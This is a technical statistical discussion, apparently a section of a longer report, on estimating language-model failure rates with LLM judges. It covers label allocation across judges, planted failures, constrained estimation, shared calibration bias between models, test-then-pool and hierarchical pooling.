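A second judge saves more labels when it catches more of the failures the first judge missed. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are failures, and the first judge flags 117 outputs, including 70 of the failures. The other 30 failures are among the 9,883 unflagged outputs. If a second judge flags 494 of those outputs, including 20 of the 30 failures, the outputs fall into three groups: flagged by the first judge, flagged only by the second, and flagged by neither. Estimating the first judge's sensitivity then takes 43% fewer labels with the best division of labels among these groups than with the best division based on the first judge's flags alone. If the second judge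 catches only 10 of the 30, the saving falls to 14%. Language models often make the same mistakes, and two judges that do will be closer to the second case.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about estimates that combine human and model ratings. Dividing human reviews unevenly among groups of outputs saves the most when the judge predicts human ratings much better in some groups than in others and the group it predicts well is large. Outputs that both judges pass usually form such a large, well-predicted group.

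The remaining risk of error comes from the outputs that neither judge flagged. With 1,000 labels, the best allocation in the example puts about 57 on outputs that the first judge flagged, 228 on those that only the second flagged and 715 on those that neither flagged. The last group contains the other 10 failures that the first judge missed, and nearly half the time the 715 labels would include none of them. An evaluator who concluded that the group contained no failures would estimate the first judge's sensitivity at 70 out of 90, or 78%, when it is 70%.

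Psychiatric surveys have used the same kind of design, with a questionnaire as the cheap first phase and an interview as the second. *Two-phase epidemiological surveys in psychiatric research* describes a Spanish survey that chose people for interview by both their questionnaire score and their family doctor's assessment, much as an evaluator might use two judges. It also notes an "optimistic" assumption in other work, that everyone with a score of zero was free of the disorder. It refers readers to several papers on whether a two-phase survey is worth doing, including Shrout and Newman's 1989 paper on surveys of rare disorders. With AI judges, the answer depends mainly on cost. A second judge's verdict costs so little compared with an expert's time that even a 14% saving would usually pay for it.

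Dividing outputs into finer groups can't make up for a lack of failures in the group where they are rarest. Holtman and colleagues warn that studies which oversample high-risk patients find few cases among low-risk patients, so researchers can't check whether the test works as well for the low-risk group. They add that tests are sometimes more sensitive where the disease is more common. If the same is true of a judge, its sensitivity may be lowest on the outputs that contribute the fewest failures to the sample.

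### Planted failures

An evaluator who can't find enough failures can have experts or another model edit acceptable outputs so that each contains a known failure, then count how many the judge flags. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 90% from one of 70% then takes 62 edited outputs per model, and nobody has to search through thousands of acceptable outputs to find failures.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, tests its judges on planted failures because real failures are too rare in its data to measure directly. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or making a mathematical error. Nearly all of the judges' flags were false alarms, so the team rewrote the instructions, changed some of the underlying models and, for most of the judges,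 required several runs to agree before raising a flag. To check that the judges would still catch serious failures, the team assembled 570 synthetic cases, between 12 and 79 per judge.

The revised judges caught all 570 planted failures. The 95% interval for sensitivity to such failures starts at 73.5% for the judge with 12 cases and 95.4% for the judge with 79. Rohlfs and colleagues say these figures do not estimate sensitivity to real failures. The team had dropped borderline cases from the set, while some of the new instructions told the judge to pass any output whose violation was a matter of judgement. A judge could therefore have become much less sensitive to moderate failures and still caught every planted one. The team also used the planted cases to choose among versions of each judge, and rejected any version of the most important judges that missed one, so the perfect score is partly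 a result of selection.

A perfect score doesn't help compare models either. If the planted failures are so obvious that the judge catches all of them on every model, the test cannot detect whether the judge's sensitivity to subtler failures differs between models.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found that planted failures can also make a judge that detects nothing look effective. In a simulated customer-support desk, a scripted agent handled refund requests correctly. A program inserted one fault into a run, such as skipping the eligibility check before a refund, and kept the correct run for comparison. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so this judge could not detect them, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the kind. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs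 just as often. After an update to the software that ran the judge's model, it flagged only 20% to 26% of the same faults, although the text it received was identical.

Mohammadi recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the correct versions from its flag rate on the faulty ones, which gives Youden's J measured on matched pairs. This difference was zero for the four kinds of fault that the first judge couldn't see. A second judge, which used the same language model but saw every step and was told to check each one, scored 100 points on those faults because it flagged every faulty version and none of the correct ones. When comparing AI models, the subtraction prevents a judge from seeming better at detecting one model's failures just because it flags that model more often.

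It is harder to tell whether planted failures resemble real ones. Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker found failures in 13. In each, the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged six of these 13 failures, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's test, p = 0.003). In the seven episodes that the judge passed, the agent's last reply read as if the case had been resolved. The program that planted the faults never produced this kind of early stop.

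Medicine has the same difficulty with studies that recruit patients already known to be ill and compare them with people from elsewhere. Holtman and colleagues cite evidence that such studies overstate a test's diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of a positive result in the ill divided by the odds in the healthy) fivefold on average. If all of that fell on sensitivity, a test that catches 70% of cases would appear to catch 92%. When fewer than one person in a thousand has the disease, they still consider this design the only option apart from databases with millions of patients. They also consider it useful early on, because a test that does badly even on obvious cases needs no further study.

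Comparing models requires planting failures in each model's own outputs. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) tested a judge on failures planted in text from three language models of different sizes. The judge caught 20% of statements that contradicted their source in the smallest model's text, 82% in the middle model's and 89% in the largest model's. A larger judge showed almost the same pattern. Planting failures only in the largest model's text would have hidden this gap of nearly 70 points. But the judge may not be the only cause of the gap, because planted contradictions may be harder to recognise in the smallest model's text. A difference on planted failures is therefore a reason to check real failures, and finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

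### Assuming limits on the judge's error rates

An evaluator may already know roughly how accurate the judge is from earlier work. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses this knowledge to estimate a model's failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. The method chooses the three values that best explain the expert labels and the judge's verdicts on unlabelled outputs, but keeps the judge's two rates within limits that the evaluator sets beforehand, such as a sensitivity between 70% and 90%.

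In simulations with correct limits, this was more accurate than prediction-powered inference, especially when there were few expert labels or the judge was poor. Narrow limits set far from the truth could remove the advantage or make the method worse. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because it reduces the random error but not the bias. Shen and colleagues also tried estimating the limits from the expert labels themselves, so that the evaluator doesn't have to guess them. On two real datasets, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by more when they also divided the outputs into groups.

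When failures are rare, a wrong assumption about the false-positive rate biases the corrected failure rate far more than a similar error in sensitivity. For small errors, each point of error in the false-positive rate causes $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as much bias as a point of error in sensitivity, or 99 times as much at a 1% failure rate. In the running example, overstating specificity by one point more than doubles B's corrected failure rate, whereas assuming a sensitivity of 70% instead of the true 80% raises it only from 1% to 1.15%. It therefore makes sense to use labels to measure the false-positive rate and to rely on assumptions for sensitivity, where labels help least.

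However, such limits can't replace a test of equal sensitivity. If the evaluator assumes that sensitivity lies between 70% and 90% on every model, that assumption rules out a difference of more than 20 points, and the results can't contradict it.

Some comparisons can be made without estimating the judge's sensitivity. With 150 flagged labels from each model in the running example, the evaluator would estimate that caught failures make up 4.0% of A's outputs, give or take 0.7 points, and 0.8% of B's, give or take 0.3. A's true failure rate can't be lower than its rate of caught failures, so it is at least about 3.3%. B could still have many missed failures, so the labels for unflagged outputs should go to B. If experts read 300 of B's unflagged outputs and find one failure, missed failures make up at most about 1.5% of B's outputs at 95% confidence. B's failure rate is then at most about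 2.6%, so B is the safer model even if the judge catches all of A's failures and fewer than half of B's.

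## When labels from one model can correct another

With shared calibration, experts label only one model's outputs, so comparing two models takes half as many labels, and correcting each additional model requires no new labels.

Fiedler tested this shortcut in May 2026 on questions from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test that Choi and colleagues also used. The test compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key, so a failure here is a wrong answer. (The paper counts a right answer as the positive class, so its sensitivity is this report's specificity, and vice versa.) Fiedler used a random third of the questions to measure the judges' errors and the rest to test the corrections. Shared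 calibration used only Qwen's labels, to imitate a team that has labels for its current model but none for a challenger.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the biology test questions correctly and Qwen answered 71.8%, so Gemma 3 led by 4.8 points. The Gemma 4 judge flagged 33% of Gemma 3's answers and 22% of Qwen's, so Gemma 3 trailed by 11.5 points in its raw verdicts. The shared correction increased that deficit to 21.8 points, with a 95% interval from 11.7 to 34.1. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results also wrongly showed Gemma 3 behind, by 12.7 points before the correction and 33.0 points after it.

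The correction made the error worse because of how the formula works. When both models get the same specificity, it cancels from the difference, and the corrected gap between failure rates is

$$\frac{f_1 - f_2}{J}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the flag rates and $J$ is Youden's J. Qwen's labels gave a J of 0.53, and 11.5 / 0.53 is about 21.8. For any judge that does better than chance, a shared correction can only stretch the raw difference. It can never repair a ranking that the judge has got wrong.

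The Gemma 4 judge had very different error rates on the two models. It wrongly flagged 25% of Gemma 3's right answers but only 2.5% of Qwen's, and it caught 44% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 55% of Qwen's. J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen, a difference of −0.35 (95% interval −0.51 to −0.19). Part of this difference may arise because the judge graded the reasoning, while answers were marked right or wrong against the key. Flagging a right answer for muddled reasoning therefore counts as a false alarm, and Gemma 3 may have produced more such answers than Qwen.

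Fiedler also gave prediction-powered inference the same total number of labels, half from each model. The method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 13.7 points (4.2 to 22.4). Doubling the labels narrowed the interval to 8.2–18.5 points, which excludes the true lead. Because the judge is so weak, this method relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma 3 apparently did better on those than on the test questions.

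### How a small mismatch becomes a large bias

Fiedler derives the bias from using one model's error rates to correct another. Restated for failures, the new model's corrected failure rate is too high by

$$\frac{\pi\,\Delta Se - (1-\pi)\,\Delta Sp}{J}$$

where $\pi$ is the new model's true failure rate, $\Delta Se$ and $\Delta Sp$ are its sensitivity and specificity minus those of the labelled model, and $J$ belongs to the labelled model. For biology with the Gemma 4 judge, the formula gives 28 points. The shared comparison was off by 27.

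Because the correction divides by J, the same mismatch causes more bias when the judge is weak. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 2.5 points higher on the new model, which fails 30% of the time. The bias is 1.3 points if J is 0.8 and 3.3 points if J is 0.3.

The simulations show the same pattern. The true gap between two models was 5 points, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity on each model. When J differed between the models by only 0.05, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true gap too rarely even for a moderately good judge, and coverage fell further as J fell. In a second set, J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. At the largest difference, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected verdicts. Prediction-powered inference with labels from each model kept coverage close to 95% in the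 first set and was comparatively stable in the second.

Shared calibration can be precise when the judge has the same error rates on A and B, as it does in the running example. With 1,000 random labels from A and none from B, the shared correction estimates the 4-point difference with a standard error of about 0.3 points, compared with 0.64 for the best division of 1,000 labels between the two models with separate failure rates. But if the judge's specificity on B differs from its 95% on A by just over 0.4 points, the resulting bias cancels the whole advantage. Such a gap would be hard to rule out, because reading 300 flagged outputs from each model would still leave the difference in specificity uncertain by more than half a point either way.

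### Equal J can hide unequal errors

To decide whether sharing is safe, Fiedler proposes estimating J on each model and checking whether the interval for the difference includes zero. Fiedler calls this condition necessary but not sufficient. Suppose, for example, that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 on one model, and 0.95 and 0.85 on another. J is 0.80 for both, but correcting the second model's failure rate with the judge's error rates on the first overstates it by 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25 percentage points.

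The failure rate makes no difference here. When J is equal, any gain in sensitivity comes with an equal loss of specificity, and both raise the flag rate. A model that fails 1% of the time would appear to fail 7.25% of the time.

A difference in J can also be a false alarm. If specificity stays at 0.90 but sensitivity falls to 0.70 on the second model, J differs by 0.20. At a failure rate of 1%, the shared correction is then wrong by only a quarter of a point. (That is still a quarter of the true rate, so it matters for a ratio.)

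The published estimates include a real example of the first problem. All differences below are Gemma 3 minus Qwen, with 95% intervals in parentheses. Differences in sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | Difference in J | Difference in sensitivity | Difference in specificity | Accuracy gap, shared correction | True accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
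| Biology, Gemma 4 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) | −11.8 (−26.2 to 2.5) | −22.9 (−29.3 to −16.6) | −21.8 | +4.8 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | −0.10 (−0.25 to 0.04) | −15.9 (−24.5 to −7.3) | +5.5 (−5.2 to 16.2) | +20.8 | +1.2 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) | −6.0 (−18.6 to 7.0) | −6.0 (−9.9 to −2.1) | −8.9 | +0.3 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) | +1.1 (−8.7 to 10.8) | −4.1 (−8.7 to 0.5) | −5.7 | +0.3 |

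In engineering, the interval for the difference in J includes zero, yet the shared correction is off by nearly 20 points. The judge caught a smaller share of Gemma 3's wrong answers and seems to have flagged a smaller share of its correct ones too. These differences partly cancel in J, but both lower Gemma 3's flag rate. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the problem, because the interval for the difference in sensitivity excludes zero. The same comparison reveals the specificity gap in mathematics with Mistral Large.

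It does not catch the problem in the last row, where all three intervals include zero but the shared correction still puts Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points (1.0 to 10.6) when the models are practically tied. Applying the formula to the observed differences in sensitivity and specificity gives a bias of about 5 points. A 4-point gap in specificity, too small to establish with these labels, was enough to create a false winner.

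A shared correction can be inaccurate when the judge is weak, even if the judge's errors don't clearly differ between models. On law questions, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers when only 33% were right. It overrated Qwen almost as much, so the errors nearly cancelled and the raw comparison happened to be almost exactly right. The shared correction turned a true lead of 2.6 points into an estimated 12.6, with an interval from −7.1 to 37.4.

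### Pooling after a test finds no difference

One appealing procedure is to test whether the judge's error rates differ between models and, if the test finds no difference, share them across models. Clinical trial researchers call this "test-then-pool". *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* describes it for control patients who joined a trial before the treatment under study was added. If a test finds that these patients differ from the current controls, researchers discard their data; otherwise, they combine the two groups.

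An evaluator using a judge usually has many expert labels for the old model and few for the new one, so the test has little power. Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 outputs from an old model and 100 from a new one as acceptable, and the judge wrongly flagged 50 of the old outputs and eight of the new. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.23, so the evaluator pools the labels and estimates the judge's specificity at 94.7%, with a 95% interval from 93.4% to 96.0%.

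Suppose the true specificities are 95% and 92%, the new model's true failure rate is 1%, and, for simplicity, the judge's sensitivity is known to be 80%. The judge flags 8.7% of the new model's outputs, and the pooled correction gives a failure rate of 4.6%, with an interval from 2.9% to 6.3%. Using only the new model's own 100 outputs would give 1.0%, with an interval from 0% to 6.8%. The pooled interval is half as wide, but it excludes the true rate.

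This result is typical. At these specificities, Fisher's test misses the difference almost four times in five, and the pooled interval then nearly always excludes the true failure rate. The whole procedure's nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about a quarter of the time.

*Effect of a preliminary test of homogeneity of stratum-specific odds ratios* (Kabaila and Tissera, 2011) found even worse coverage in a standard medical analysis. Researchers with two groups of patients often test whether an odds ratio is the same in both, and report one pooled interval if the test doesn't reject equality. For group sizes taken from a real study of coffee and heart attacks, with between 449 and 1,092 patients or controls in each cell of the design, the nominal 95% intervals covered both true odds ratios only 13% of the time in the worst case. Larger samples don't fix this, because the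 pooled interval narrows as the test becomes able to detect smaller differences. There is always some difference that the test can miss but that is still large enough, relative to the interval's width, to cause poor coverage.

Raising the test's significance level helps a little. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* reports that proponents of test-then-pool recommended a level of 0.1 or 0.2 instead of 0.05. At 0.2, the evaluator in the example would still pool more than half the time. The *Fill-it-up* design pools only after an equivalence test has shown that the groups are similar. This is sounder, but it removes most of the saving in labels, because showing that two specificities of 95% lie within 2 points of each other takes about 2,000 acceptable outputs per model. An evaluator with that many labels from the new model hardly needs the old ones. The effort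 could still be worthwhile if the same judge and models come up in many later evaluations.

*Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (2023) constructs an interval that remains valid after the test, but reports that it may not be much narrower than an interval from the unbiased sample alone.

Another approach skips the test and shows how the conclusion depends on the possible bias. In *Introducing the b-value*, Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) combine an unbiased but imprecise estimate with a precise but possibly biased one, and compute a confidence interval for each assumed limit on the bias. The b-value is the limit at which a significant result stops being significant. They recommend combining the two estimates with a soft-thresholding estimator because it had the lowest worst-case error of the three they compared.

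The same reasoning works with the bias formula for judges. In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 3 21.8 points behind. A specificity 15 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen would be enough to produce that whole gap between two equally good models. An evaluator who reports this figure lets readers ask whether a 15-point difference is plausible. (The labels put the actual difference at 23 points.)

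### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model is a middle course between pooling all the data and pooling none. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) applies one to a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. With so few positives, a small error in the estimated specificity could mean that most of them were false, and the same problem arises with a model that rarely fails. The survey's researchers had 13 earlier studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity, and they pooled each set as if the test performed equally well in every study.

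Gelman and Carpenter instead let every study have its own rates. On the log-odds scale, the specificity in study $j$ comes from a normal distribution:

$$\ln\frac{Sp_j}{1-Sp_j} \sim N(\mu, \sigma)$$

Sensitivity has a distribution of the same form. If $\sigma$ is zero, all studies share one specificity, which is complete pooling. If $\sigma$ is very large, each study's estimate depends almost entirely on its own data. In between, the less data a study has, the more its estimate depends on the other studies.

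Three studies of sensitivity were too few to estimate $\sigma$ from the data alone. With a weak prior on $\sigma$, the 95% interval for the share of people with antibodies ran from 0% to 16%. A stronger prior, which assumed that the rates vary little between studies, narrowed it to 0.1–2.1%. Gelman and Carpenter argue that complete pooling also depends on a prior, since it amounts to assuming that $\sigma$ is exactly zero, and that it understates the uncertainty.

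For a judge, each compared model takes the place of a study. The next table applies the method to the new model with eight false alarms in 100, assuming that earlier models had an average specificity of 95%. The calculation uses a normal approximation, and the true values are 92% and 1%.

| Treatment of the new model | Specificity (95% interval) | Corrected failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
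| Own labels only | 92.0% (84.8–96.5%) | 1.0% (0–6.8%) |
| Partial pooling, $\sigma$ = 1 | 92.4% (86.1–96.0%) | 1.6% (0–6.2%) |
| Partial pooling, $\sigma$ = 0.3 | 94.0% (90.8–96.1%) | 3.6% (0–6.3%) |
| Pooled with the old model's 1,000 | 94.7% (93.4–96.0%) | 4.6% (2.9–6.3%) |

Both versions of partial pooling give intervals that contain the true failure rate, but neither narrows the interval much. The new model's 100 outputs leave its specificity uncertain, and other models can reduce that uncertainty only to the extent that $\sigma$ is small.

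With two or three models, the evaluator effectively has to choose $\sigma$, and a value that suits laboratory tests may not suit judges. The stronger prior in the antibody analysis implied a $\sigma$ of about 0.3. In Fiedler's biology data, the Gemma 4 judge's specificity was 97.5% on one model and 74.6% on the other, a gap of 2.6 on the log-odds scale. With a $\sigma$ of 0.3, that gap would be about six standard deviations from zero, so the prior would give it almost no probability and pull the two specificity estimates together. Even a $\sigma$ of 0.3 leaves substantial uncertainty when failures are rare. It lets specificity range from about 93.4% to 96.2% around an average of 95%, which moves B's corrected failure rate by about 2 points either way if B has no labels of its own.

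Shen and colleagues place hard limits on a judge's error rates, and these limits serve a similar purpose. An evaluator could set them using another model's labels, but that would bring back the assumption behind shared calibration.

### One labelled set and a check on every model

*Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan's method, uses one labelled set to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected labels. To check the curve on each new model, the evaluator collects 50 to 200 labels and subtracts the converted score from the true label on each output. If the average of these residuals is close to zero, the evaluator uses the curve for that model. Otherwise, the evaluator either fits a new curve for that model or declines to report an absolute level.

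The residual check is more direct than a comparison of J because it tests for bias in the quantity that the evaluator will report. It can therefore catch offsetting changes in sensitivity and specificity that leave J the same but shift the average. The errors may still cancel across different kinds of output, as Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge. A model can then pass overall even though the curve is wrong for some users or topics.

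They tried the method in December 2025 on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five configurations of Llama models. The base configuration supplied the labelled set. The others were a rerun with a different random seed, a larger model, a changed system prompt, and a version told to give poor, confusing answers. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano. The reference labels were quality scores from GPT-5, not from people, so the experiment tests whether a cheap model's scores can stand in for an expensive model's.

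With labels on 5% of the base outputs, the method ordered 99% of the pairs of configurations correctly. It cost $4.05 for 5,000 prompts and five configurations, including $3.50 for the judge and $0.55 for about 250 reference labels. Labelling all 25,000 outputs would have cost $55, about 14 times as much. The method ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average across all the sample sizes and labelling fractions tested.

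These costs leave out the checks, which Landesberg and Narayan say add 10–20% at first. At the same price per label, checking the other four configurations with 50 to 200 labels each would cost $0.44 to $1.76, adding 11–43% and reducing the saving to between 9 and 12 times. The checks matter far more when experts do the labelling, because the judge's cost is then negligible. A shared set of 250 labels plus four checks of 200 takes 1,050 labels, compared with 1,250 if each of the five models gets its own 250. Checks of 50 reduce the total to 450 but can detect only a large bias.

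In the experiment, three of the four configurations passed the check, and the deliberately unhelpful one failed. The curve overstated that configuration's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it still ranked last. This was about as obvious as a failure can be, and the result came from labelling 25% of outputs, not the 5% used for the cost figures. A separate test on programming problems found a subtler failure. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the curve overstated its quality by 6.5 points (p = 0.006).

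When failures are rare, an evaluator can do a simple version of the check by comparing the failure rate from the shared correction with the rate in a small random sample. In the earlier example, where the judge's specificity was 95% on A but 90% on B, the shared correction gave B a failure rate of 7.6%. If experts label 200 random outputs from B and find two failures, the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 3.6%, which clearly contradicts the shared correction.

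The same 200 labels would not reveal a serious loss of sensitivity. If specificity is 95% on both models but the judge catches only 40% of B's failures instead of 80%, the shared correction gives an estimated failure rate of 0.5%, which is half the true rate but still well inside the interval. Passing this check therefore doesn't justify pooling.

An evaluator who has collected the check labels can use them whatever the check finds. Landesberg and Narayan note that adding the average residual to the converted scores corrects the overall level, although they prefer fitting a new curve. For a model like B, an even simpler option is to treat the 200 labels as model-specific and weight the flagged and unflagged outputs by their true shares. This estimates B's failure rate with a standard error of about 0.7 points and requires no assumptions about A. A shared correction built from 1,000 random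 labels on A would have a standard error of about 0.9 points for B, even if the judge's error rates on the two models were the same.
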